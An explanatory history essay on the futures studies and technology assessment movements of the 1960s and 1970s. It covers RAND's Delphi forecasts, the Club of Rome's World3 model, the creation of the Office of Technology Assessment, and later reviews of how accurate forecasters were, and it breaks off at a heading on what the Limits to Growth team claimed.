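# What the futures studies and technology assessment movements of the 1970s got right and wrong about governing technology

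## What were the futures and technology assessment movements?

In the 1960s and early 1970s, several groups, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, tried to predict how technology would affect society early enough to act on their predictions. They included people who had spent years planning for nuclear war, refugees from Nazism who distrusted such people, industrialists worried about pollution and population growth, and members of the US Congress who no longer wanted to rely on the executive branch's word on technical questions.

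Two fields came out of this. *Futures studies*, also called futurology or futures research, is the organised study of possible, probable and preferable futures. *Technology assessment* is the study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, to inform public decisions about it. The best-known product of the period is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book about population, industry and the environment that the Club of Rome, an international group, commissioned. The best-known institution is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995.

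A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, usually with a date. A *scenario* describes one possible future in detail without claiming that it will happen. Events can therefore prove a forecast wrong, whereas a scenario can at worst be useless or misleading.

### Prediction and its critics

The attempt to make forecasting a science came largely from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of American military research in the Second World War. In 1964 two of its researchers, Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon, published a long-range forecasting study. They had asked experts, over several rounds of questionnaires (the Delphi method), when various developments might occur, including nuclear war, mining on the moon, chemical control of ageing, and computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence. According to the historian Jenny Andersson's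 account of this work and the reaction against it, *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012), Helmer hoped for a general theory of prediction that would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry".

American military planners took an interest in futures studies because they wanted to anticipate Soviet nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn, a theorist of nuclear war at RAND, described the alternative consequences of a nuclear conflict in books published in 1960 and 1962. Kristóf and Nováky (2023), in *The Story of Futures Studies*, regard these as the field's first use of scenario planning. Civilian officials then took an interest, hoping to take a longer view in economic and social policy. In 1964 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked the sociologist Daniel Bell to set up a group on the next twenty-five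 years of American society. Its members included Kahn, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Soviet planners had their own version of futures studies, *prognostik*, with roots in the first five-year plans.

Critics took up the subject early. Ossip Flechtheim, a Ukrainian-born Jewish Marxist in exile in New York, coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s. He used it for a more systematic kind of utopian thinking, not for prediction, and wanted people to ask which futures are desirable as well as which are likely. Otherwise, he argued, forecasters would merely project the destructive trends of the present, such as the arms race, and treat them as fate. His book *Futurologie* opens with two encyclopaedia entries for the word. The West German entry describes a systematic and critical analysis of future issues, while the East German entry describes an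 attempt by bourgeois scientists in imperialist states to foretell the development of capitalism.

Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political writer, reached a similar position from the liberal right. In *The Art of Conjecture*, published in French in 1964, he argued that there are no facts about the future, only several possible developments between which people can choose. He deliberately used "art" rather than "science" in the title. Robert Jungk, a journalist who had written a bestseller about the making of the atomic bomb, was much ruder about the American forecasters. After meeting them at a conference at Yale, he described them to German newspaper readers as social engineers who might bring about the war they were predicting. His own method was the "future workshop", in which people such as the residents of a neighbourhood or those involved in running a hospital discussed their fears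 and wishes and what to do about them.

Andersson describes the quarrel as one between the future as an *is*, an object that already has traces for scientists to find, and the future as a *becoming*, which people make by imagination and will. The two sides also disagreed about who should have the expertise. In 1968 Jungk and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung launched an organisation called Mankind 2000, whose founders complained that governments, armed forces and large companies paid for at least four fifths of all research on the future, though this was a campaigner's rough estimate. They wanted counter-expertise, meaning people outside those institutions who could produce their own futures and challenge the official ones. Their project led to the World Futures Studies Federation, which took shape at a congress in Bucharest in 1972, where a Romanian party representative objected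 to the "s" in "futures" because party doctrine allowed for only one future.

The split between the forecasters and the critical wing was less clean than either side liked to think. De Jouvenel's project on possible futures, *Futuribles*, began with a grant from the American Ford Foundation, whose officers wanted a liberal alternative to Marxist planning and complained when de Jouvenel drifted into philosophy. Several later leaders of the critical wing told Andersson that members had not known about these connections. Bell, on the forecasters' side, cared less about prediction than about laying out alternatives for policymakers, which was not far from de Jouvenel's approach. The remaining disagreement was over whose alternatives they were and whether the public had any part in drawing them up.

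### The Club of Rome

The Club of Rome belonged to neither camp. Its founders were Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager with Fiat and Olivetti, and Alexander King, a British scientist who ran science policy at the OECD, the organisation of the richer market economies. In April 1968 Peccei brought together scientists, economists and officials in Rome. The foreword to *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) gives their number as thirty, while *A seed planted for the planet* (2026), the Club's own account of its origins, gives it as 36. The meeting broke down in arguments over words, and a handful of participants founded the Club afterwards at Peccei's home. By 1972 it had about seventy members of twenty-five nationalities, none of them in public office, and it intended never to exceed a hundred. The founders thought that poverty, pollution, unemployment and other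 problems formed a single "problematique", which governments could not grasp because they took the problems one at a time. To make policymakers and the public see the whole, they engaged a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which built a computer model of the world called World3 and wrote *The Limits to Growth* from its results.

### How Congress came to want technology assessment

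American legislators started from a more practical complaint. By the early 1960s research and development was taking a growing share of the federal budget, and Congress had to approve the money without being able to judge the programmes. In 1963 the House science committee, whose workload had grown with the race to the moon, set up a subcommittee on science, research and development under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat. That same year Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money.

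Daddario had a wider interest in the side effects of technology, especially on the environment. Rachel Carson's attack on the pesticide DDT, *Silent Spring*, had appeared in 1962, and Ralph Nader's book on unsafe cars in 1965. The phrase "technology assessment" first appeared in a public document in 1966, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*. The chapter *Future Technology* says that Philip Yeager, who worked for Daddario, introduced it. A year later Daddario put forward a bill for a Technology Assessment Board, with a definition that the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) reprints at length. An assessment should uncover desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, and list and analyse the possible courses of action for the decision-maker. Daddario stated that this "is not technological forecasting". It would use prediction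 only to expose what a programme might lead to, and would concentrate on short-term effects that natural science could measure. It would judge by people's present values, because changes in values are slow and hard to predict.

That is a big exclusion, since much of a technology's effect on a society comes from changing what people want and will put up with. Daddario's definition also didn't settle the meaning of the term. In 1970 a White House staff on national goals defined technology assessment as "nothing more than a systematic planning or forecasting process", more or less the reverse of his definition.

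Critics saw technology assessment as regulation under another name. Some industry leaders called it "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that human societies are too complex for any committee to trace a technology's effects, even its past effects, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco for similar reasons. (David Collingridge made a related point, known as the control dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change while nobody yet knows its effects.) Daddario answered that the subcommittee did not intend to regulate every gadget, and from then on the sponsors talked less about steering technology and more about giving Congress facts of its own.

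Historians therefore have to decide how far to believe the later speeches. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concludes that the wish for advice independent of the executive branch mattered more to the founding of the OTA than the wish to control environmental damage. Bartlett and others were already arguing for independent advice in 1963, three years before the term technology assessment existed, which suggests that the argument was more than a way to win votes. The last change the House made to the bill also supports Kunkle's conclusion. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the president would in effect control the new office's board, and the House replaced the outside appointees with members of Congress. It then passed the bill 256 to 118, and President Nixon signed it on 13 October 1972.

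### The supersonic transport

The dispute over the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner designed to fly faster than sound, did more than any other to make Congress doubt the executive's figures. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to paying for its development. His message to Congress acknowledged that the technical problems might prove too hard, the aircraft might not pay, or the public might not tolerate the sonic boom, the explosive noise heard on the ground all along a supersonic flight path. This was a decent early technology assessment, but trouble followed when answers to these questions started to arrive.

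*The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history from the 1970s, describes how the US government handled the aircraft's sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the project, had aircraft make sonic booms over Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months. Only 73 per cent of the residents polled felt they could learn to live with the booms, and more than 15,000 people complained. The project's director, General Jewell Maxwell, still maintained in 1968 that people would come to accept them. Daddario's rule of judging by present values would have disallowed that argument, which is a point in the rule's favour. The design grew from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and the expected boom grew with it. In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews. Both were unfavourable, and the outside experts on one of them recommended ending government support. Nixon went ahead with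 the project and kept the reviews confidential, and an official later assured Congress that there was no evidence of likely significant harm to the environment.

By 1970 scientists were testifying on both sides. Physics Today (1974) published a complaint that a senator's view of the aircraft had depended on "one set of scientists or another". The House passed the 1970 funding by 176 votes to 172, but the Senate then rejected it by 52 to 41. The project ended in 1971, after nearly a billion dollars had been spent.

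Congress seems to have needed more than better information. One of the two reviews was already public when Congress voted the money in 1969, and it made almost no difference to the vote. A national campaign followed, which owed much to William Shurcliff, a Boston physicist. He ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in the evenings from a home office, using only public information. Senators who had voted for the aircraft changed sides once their opponents and voters were asking about it in an election year.

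### What each group meant by governing technology

Nearly all the founding work falls within a single decade:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1964 | Helmer and Gordon publish RAND's long-range forecasting study |
| 1966 | The term "technology assessment" first appears in a public document |
| 1967 | Daddario introduces a first bill for a Technology Assessment Board |
| 1968 | Peccei, King and others found the Club of Rome; Mankind 2000 holds its first meeting |
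| 1971 | Congress ends the supersonic transport project |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth* appears; Congress creates the OTA |
| 1973 | The World Futures Studies Federation adopts its statutes in Paris |
| 1974 | The OTA begins work in earnest |
| 1984 | Peccei dies, and King takes over the Club of Rome |
| 1995 | Congress ends the OTA's funding |

These people wanted different things from a government. To the forecasters and their clients, governing technology meant finding out what was coming and planning money and effort to suit. Flechtheim, Jungk and de Jouvenel thought of it as choosing, and Jungk thought ordinary citizens had to take part. The Club of Rome set out to warn, but its Executive Committee also wanted to reach a stable world economy by "planned measures, rather than by chance or catastrophe" (Club of Rome 1972). The committee held that this required a change of values at every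 level from the individual to the world. Daddario's group in Congress began with the idea of an early-warning system and ended up with something closer to an aid to choosing, meant only for legislators.

The later term *anticipatory governance* covers much of what these movements were trying to do. It means preparing institutions to respond to several possible futures of a technology while its makers are still developing it. Many people now want the same for *advanced AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also called frontier models.

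Such efforts can be judged by their accuracy, influence and survival. Accuracy is a clear test only for forecasts. A warning may turn out false because people heeded it, so judging it means estimating what would have happened otherwise, which is harder. Influence depends on whether the people with power to decide had the work in front of them and acted differently because of it. Survival matters because a body that has closed can't advise anybody, though a body can also last a long time by avoiding every subject that might get it into trouble. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, Nixon asked reviewers for their opinion of the supersonic transport and overruled them, although they were right.

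## How did futurists forecast, and how accurate were they?

Most forecasters of the 1960s either asked experts when developments would happen or extended a trend, and their results were mixed. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Slightly under half arrived in time, though the forecasts about computers and communication were far more accurate than the rest. RAND's expert panels did well on satellites and contraception, but badly on fusion power, weather control and moon bases.

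### The Delphi method

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method to avoid the usual faults of committees, where people defer to the most senior person or the best talker and dislike abandoning a position they have taken in public. Delphi keeps the experts apart and sends them questionnaires. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists its basic features: the experts don't learn who gave which answer, they get a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the group's final view is a statistic, so they don't have to agree on a text.

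Suppose an organiser asks seven experts in which year half of all homes will have some new device. They answer 1975, 1978, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2020. The median, or middle answer, is 1985. The quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, are 1978 and 2000. The organiser sends these three dates to everybody and asks the two experts outside the quartiles for their reasons. The one who answered 1975 knows of a company with a working model. The one who answered 2020 points out that the device needs a new cable under every street. All seven read both reasons, without names, and answer again: 1978, 1980, 1983, 1988, 1990, 1995 and 2015. The median is now 1988, and the gap between the quartiles has shrunk from 22 years to 15. The organiser can repeat this until the answers stop changing.

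The best-known example is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), carried out at RAND. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least once. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and Bertrand de Jouvenel, who doubted that a science of the future was possible. The respondents included 20 engineers and 17 physical scientists, but only nine social scientists.

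In the first round the science panel named inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, which gave a list of 49. In the second, each member spread a probability for each invention over several time periods, and the RAND team worked out the year by which that member gave it an even chance. The panel roughly agreed on ten items. The team chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions, asked the dissenters for reasons, and in the last round showed the panel what the minority had argued. Two of the items went like this (medians, with quartiles in brackets):

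| Forecast | Round two | Round three | Round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The genetics answers behaved as the method's inventors had hoped. The drug answers were stranger: the median moved 67 years earlier in two rounds. Between rounds, Gordon and Helmer had changed the question from "popular use" of such drugs to use that was widespread, socially accepted and free of narcotics and alcohol. The new wording is, if anything, stricter, which should have moved the date later. The most likely explanation is that people had read the original question in quite different ways.

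Panel membership also changed a lot. Depending on the panel, between 36 and 53 per cent of the participants answered only one of the four questionnaires. Across all the repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles shrank to about five eighths of its original size, but some of that narrowing may have come from different people answering different questions. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged both problems.

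They also found that, on average, the gap between the quartiles was about as long as the time until the median date, with the median a third of the way along it. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years ahead, the quartiles would be about 1988 and 2024. These figures measure how far experts differ from one another, not how likely they are to be right, since a panel can agree closely and still be wrong. Andersson observes that people came to treat convergence of opinion as accuracy of prediction.

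### Cross-impact analysis and trend extrapolation

Delphi panels estimate the date of each event separately, although one event often makes another more or less likely. Gordon and Helmer devised *cross-impact analysis* in the mid-1960s to account for these effects, at first as a promotional game for Kaiser Aluminum. The analyst lists the events, asks experts for the probability of each, and then asks how each probability would change if one of the other events happened.

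Suppose experts put the probability of cheap satellite links by 1980 at 50 per cent and that of electronic newspapers at 20 per cent, and would raise the second figure to 40 per cent if the satellite links arrived. The newspapers' overall probability must equal 0.5 × 0.4 plus 0.5 times their probability without the links. The first term is already 0.2, so the estimates imply that electronic newspapers are impossible without the links. If the experts raised the 40 per cent to 50, the probability without the links would have to be negative, so their estimates would contradict each other. Once the estimates are consistent, a computer draws the events at random, one at a time, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events after each draw, and repeats the run many times to see how often each event happens. The method is good at exposing muddled beliefs, but its inputs are still guesses, and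 it needs many of them. For 49 events, experts must judge 49 × 48, or 2,352, possible influences.

*Trend extrapolation* needs no panel. The forecaster finds a quantity with a steady history and extends the curve. Something that has doubled every two years, for example, is forecast to be 32 times as large in ten years. *The Futurists*, a Time magazine essay of the period, called extrapolation the basic tool of forecasting. The method works as long as whatever drives the trend continues, but the curve alone can't show whether it will.

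But experts who override a trend can be less accurate than the trend. RAND's population panel expected growth to slow early as birth control spread. Its median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, well below the figure Gordon and Helmer got by extending past growth. The actual population was about 6.1 billion.

### What the RAND panels got right

Gordon and Helmer collected the median dates into sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000. Some of the items are specific enough to check:

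| Forecast | Median date (quartiles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global system of communications satellites | 1968 (1967–1970) | In service by 1969 |
| Simple, cheap and effective contraception | 1970 (1970–1983) | Already on sale, and in wide use by 1970 |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power station by 2000 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | About three decades late |
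| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | First lasting successes in patients around 2000 |

The space forecasts were the least accurate. The space panel expected that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the moon and crews would have flown past Mars and Venus. Its members agreed closely about the events of the next fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the members expected to keep. The panel was in effect reporting a plan that depended on Congress continuing to fund it.

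The automation panel expected direct links between shops and banks to check customers' credit, automatic libraries, and computers that interpret medical symptoms, all of which now exist in some form. It was much worse at judging which advances would be hard. Its median date for newspapers delivered electronically and printed at home was later than its dates for a machine with an IQ of 150 and for a universal language evolving from automated communication. Gordon and Helmer put the home newspaper in their sketch of the year 2100.

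Almost the whole automation panel expected unemployment caused by machines to be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Gordon and Helmer went further and imagined most of the population living "economically useless" lives, with service jobs needing protection from robots. In 2000 American unemployment was about 4 per cent. The panel favoured new kinds of job and retraining as remedies, and rated a law to protect service jobs as ineffective and undesirable.

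In June 1963 the war panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war was 10 per cent within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty-five. By January 1964 the twenty-five-year estimate had dropped to about 20 per cent. Andersson's history misreports these estimates as a quarter of the experts describing nuclear war as highly probable, which is a much more alarming claim.

One panel member objected that publishing a forecast can change what happens. Gordon and Helmer replied with a mathematical argument. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after somebody announces that its probability is *x*. Suppose that warnings lead people to take precautions, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.6 − 0.5*x*. A forecaster who announces 60 per cent will then bring the real probability down to 30 per cent, but one who announces 40 per cent will be right, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. As long as *f* has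 no sudden jumps, at least one forecast will always match the probability it produces, so a forecast can allow for its own effect without circular reasoning. But nobody knows *f*, and a forecaster who does know it may prefer to announce 60 per cent, since that leaves the world safer.

### The Year 2000

Kahn left RAND and in 1961 co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. In 1967 he and Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which brought together five years of the institute's work on the future. Without polling a panel, they listed a hundred innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century" and claimed that, for each one, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success by 2000. They added that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates.

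Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list soon after the deadline. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently graded each forecast on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet" and a 5 an absurd one. About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, with an average grade of 2 or better. Albright then sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were right, but no other field, including defence, health, materials, aerospace and lifestyle, got much above half.

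The judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication by satellite, laser and "light pipes"; pervasive use of computers in business; satellite broadcasts direct to homes; and a range of uses for lasers. They gave their lowest ratings to forecasts of human hibernation (for hours or months), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence from the ground.

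Albright's explanation is that computing and communications already had sustained trends in 1967. Capability was rising and cost was falling, and cheaper equipment let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. This is plausible, but one field in one list is little evidence about whether a forecaster could have picked out the right trends in advance. The economist John Kay argues that somebody who extended the historic pace of change from 1966 would have expected far more than happened in transport, drugs and new materials, and would have underestimated the pace only in electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* likewise counts computers and mobile phones as exceptions to the general rule that technology forecasts are too optimistic. So forecasters in computing succeeded at naming things that would exist, but they could still badly underestimate how much people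 would use them.

Kay also points out that some of the failed forecasts were technically feasible. Automated grocery and department stores could have been built, but people didn't want them (online shopping has since made this a weaker example). A panel of engineers can estimate when something could be built, but whether people will buy it and what it will replace depend on prices and habits. Neither RAND nor Hudson had a method for answering those questions.

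### Why hit rates are hard to interpret

Kahn and Wiener didn't attach probabilities to the items on their list, so we can't judge their calibration from the share that came true. A forecaster who gets 45 out of 100 predictions right is perfectly calibrated if each was given a 45 per cent chance, but far too confident if each was given a 95 per cent chance.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to recover the probabilities Kahn and Wiener had in mind for their first 100 forecasts. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If the first 100 were all more likely than these, each must have had a probability above 83 per cent, which fits their remark about agreeing with 90 to 95 per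 cent of the estimates. On that reading they were very overconfident. Untrained people who claim 90 per cent confidence on general knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, while Kahn and Wiener were right 45 per cent of the time.

Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which they agreed only that most of the items had a good chance of happening. They had also written that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. That disclaimer is hard to take seriously next to a list headed "very likely", but it shows how a futurist could make a forecast and still call it a scenario.

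The measured accuracy also depends on the grader. Under Albright's rule, a forecast with seven grades of 2 and one of 3 averages 2.125 and fails, although seven of the eight judges think it came true. The futurist Andy Hines graded the same hundred forecasts alone and found that 49 per cent had clearly happened by 2000, with another 25 per cent close. A more lenient grader could therefore have reported 74 per cent. The eight judges agreed least on vague items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

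Graders disagree widely about the accuracy of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Peter Diamandis, a supporter, counted 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more as nearly correct, or 86 per cent in total. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the list Diamandis had cited and put its accuracy at 7 per cent.

That was part of a wider review in 2022, in which Luu took the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. None had a good record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970) and was the most widely read futurist of the decade, was mostly too vague to grade. When he was specific, Luu found, he tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

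For comparison, Luu included some people with better records and found that they either knew their subject in great depth or made very cautious predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mainly by betting against other people's rash claims. The futurists with poor records tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything and never looked seriously at their past mistakes. This fits other research on forecasting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, knowing that they had succeeded.

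Caplan's score shows why a high hit rate needn't be impressive. It should be compared with what an informed person would have said at the time about the same list, and Muehlhauser notes that no such baseline exists for *The Year 2000*. Holden Karnofsky had the same problem when he compared Asimov's record with Clarke's on his blog, Cold Takes. Their hit rates were similar, but Clarke's successes looked less impressive, and Karnofsky could find no clear numerical standard for a good score. Modern forecasters avoid part of this problem by attaching a probability and a date to a precise question and scoring the result.

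### Sackman's attack on Delphi

By the early 1970s companies and governments had commissioned hundreds of Delphi studies, including some in Japan and the Soviet Union. Harold Sackman, a researcher at RAND itself, thought most of them were probably worthless. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 of them and measured the method against professional standards that psychologists had set for questionnaires and experiments. The method failed nearly all of these standards. Organisers picked their experts without a repeatable rule and wrote vague questions, and panel members gave snap judgements on complicated matters. Sackman also found considerable evidence that laymen and experts often gave indistinguishable answers, which weakens the case for a method that relies on experts' authority.

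Sackman's most serious charge was that Delphi produced consensus through manipulated group suggestion, because people moved towards the median after the organiser had shown it to them. He thought anonymity made this worse, because nobody had to answer for an opinion. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had tested it properly, but admitted that the case against most of the actual studies was "suggested, but not proven".

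Gordon and Helmer had anticipated much of this. They thought that ambiguity, bias and uneven expertise were at least as bad in ordinary committees, and that the fair comparison was with the casual guesses planners would otherwise use. Joseph Coates, a technology assessment specialist, replied to Sackman in a 1975 article, "In Defense of Delphi". Coates regarded the method as a last resort for questions with no adequate model, useful for alerting people to a problem's complexity, and thought Sackman had held it to a standard meant for something else. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, Helmer argued that a long-term forecast should be judged by whether it helps its users separate genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind.

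RAND also tested Delphi experimentally in 1968, asking groups of students almanac questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Anonymous feedback improved the groups' estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse. These results favour Delphi, but the students were estimating facts that already existed, and Sackman's complaint was that nobody had checked the forecasts against events. Delphi seems to be a decent way to pool what a group knows, which helps little when nobody in the group knows the answer. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers, above all in medicine, now use it to establish agreement among experts.

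### Outdated assumptions

*Forecasting* (1978), by the political scientist William Ascher, compared decades of American forecasts about population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with the outcomes, to see which features of a forecast were associated with accuracy. Elaborate methods made little difference. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the forecaster's core assumptions were right, and these were often out of date, a problem Ascher called "assumption drag". American population forecasters, for example, kept assuming the low birth rates of the 1930s after the postwar baby boom had begun.

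This explains the RAND space forecasts better than any fault in Delphi does. The panel assumed that the political will behind the race to the moon would last. More rounds of questionnaires would only have increased agreement on that mistaken assumption.

Gordon and Helmer's weapons panel provides a rough measure of how much such assumptions matter. Its members estimated a date for each weapon, first assuming that things carried on as they were and then assuming a crash programme. In the last round they had to give a single date, which meant guessing whether the government would order a crash programme. Their precision, measured by the spread of their answers, fell by 30 per cent, and they found the government's decision harder to predict than the engineering.

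### The telephone in hindsight

One way to test foresight is to look at what people expected of an old technology when it was new. The US National Science Foundation paid for several such *retrospective technology assessments* in the 1970s, including one on the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. The best known is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who had been a respondent in the 1964 RAND study. Pool's team collected predictions about the telephone made between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War and compared them with what happened.

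Some early forecasts were remarkably good. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network of wires running into houses and offices like gas and water pipes, with a central exchange to connect any two of them. The chief engineer of the British Post Office, by contrast, thought that Britain had little need of the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. Pool found that the successful forecasters tended to combine technical knowledge with a sense of who would pay for the service and how much. The RAND panels lacked that knowledge. Several of the good forecasters also ran the telephone company, so they were partly predicting their own actions.

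Social effects were harder to assess, even with hindsight. The telephone helped companies move their offices away from factories and into city skyscrapers, because managers no longer had to send messengers down to the street. It also helped people and businesses spread into the suburbs. An assessor in 1880 who predicted only one of these effects would have been right, but would have misled a city planner who relied on that prediction alone.

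## Was The Limits to Growth wrong?

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that oil and metals would run out by 2000, though people who dismiss it often say it did. The book should be judged on its arithmetic about how long reserves last, its computer model of the world, and its general warning about growth. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses estimates of reserves that were bound to rise. The model matched the growth of the next few decades fairly well, but the part that produces a collapse remains untested. The warning has held up badly for metals and well for carbon dioxide.

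### How World3 works

Meadows and colleagues used *system dynamics*, rather than an expert panel or a simple trend. This method uses computers to model quantities that accumulate and affect one another through feedback loops. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had developed it to explain, for example, why companies hire too many people and then lay them off. In June 1970 he attended a Club of Rome meeting in Bern and, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), sketched a model of the world on the flight home. His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that developed it into World3. Hecox's *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976) reports that the work took eighteen months and that the Volkswagen Foundation funded it with a $250,000 grant.

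World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution. Each contains *stocks*, which are amounts of something, and *flows*, which raise or lower them. People are a stock, with births and deaths as its flows. Factories and machines are another, which investment raises and wear reduces. The computer moves forward in short steps of time, and at each step it calculates

new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow).

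Only 12 of the roughly 150 equations in World3 track stocks such as population, and another 21 set the flows that change them. The rest describe how one thing affects another, such as how much longer people live if they have more food. They need more than 400 numbers, some of them little better than guesses. A columnist for American Scientist, who rewrote the program line by line, found many debatable choices in it. For example, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. World3 multiplies these four effects and keeps the answer between 20 and 80 years. Adding them would have been an equally obvious choice and can give very different results.

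The team treated the world as a single country, all minerals and fuels as one resource, and all long-lived pollutants as one pollution level.

Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories produce more of the goods needed to build factories. Other loops restrain growth. When population rises, for example, each person has less food, so more people die. Growth would end smoothly if these restraints acted promptly, but many act late. A baby takes about fifteen years to grow old enough to have children, and some cancers appear twenty years after the exposure that caused them. In a separate study of the pesticide DDT, the team supposed that the world began cutting its use in 1970 and stopped in 2000. In this scenario, the amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995.

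Delay does the most damage when growth is fast. Suppose a pollutant causes its first visible harm twenty years after its release, and emissions double every fifteen years. By the time people see that emissions have passed the safe level, emissions are 2.5 times that level. If emissions doubled only every seventy years, they would be about 22 per cent above it. Meadows and colleagues compared this with driving a car, where a driver with slow reactions has to go slowly.

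Overshooting a limit leads to collapse when the overshoot also lowers the limit. Otherwise, a population could fall back a little and then settle. Goats without predators can strip the plants from a hillside until the soil erodes, and the land then feeds fewer goats than before. In World3, soil erosion and mineral depletion have the same effect.

### The runs

The *standard run* assumes that people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970, and that in 1970 the earth held 250 years' supply of resources at that year's rate of use. Extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until about half the resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter of the resources remain (Turner 2008, *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*). Industry can then no longer replace worn-out machinery. Its output falls, and so do farming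 and health care, which depend on fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population grows for a while longer because many people are young, then drops as the death rate rises.

The team then removed one obstacle after another, with most of the changes starting in 1975:

| Run | What the team changed | What ended growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Twice the resources | Pollution |
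| Nuclear power and recycling | Twice the resources, and a quarter as much new material per unit of output | Pollution |
| Pollution control | The same, and a quarter as much pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| Higher yields | The same, and double the crop yields | Pollution, because industry grew fourfold |
| Birth control | Pollution control run, plus no unwanted births | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
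| Comprehensive technology | All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution, before 2100 |
| Stabilised world | Most of these, with population and capital held steady | Deliberate policy, without a collapse |

In the model, stopping population growth alone doesn't prevent collapse, because industry keeps expanding until it runs short of resources. Stopping capital growth alone also fails. In the first run that avoids collapse, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaces worn-out capital. Spending also shifts from goods to food and services. Average income settles at about $1,800, half the American average and three times the world average in 1970.

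The team also tried a gentler version, in which couples choose to have two children, so population takes decades to level off. It ended with a larger population and lower income per person. When the same policies started in 2000 instead of 1975, the simulated world used about as many resources during the 25-year delay as it did in 125 years under the gentler version.

### What the team claimed

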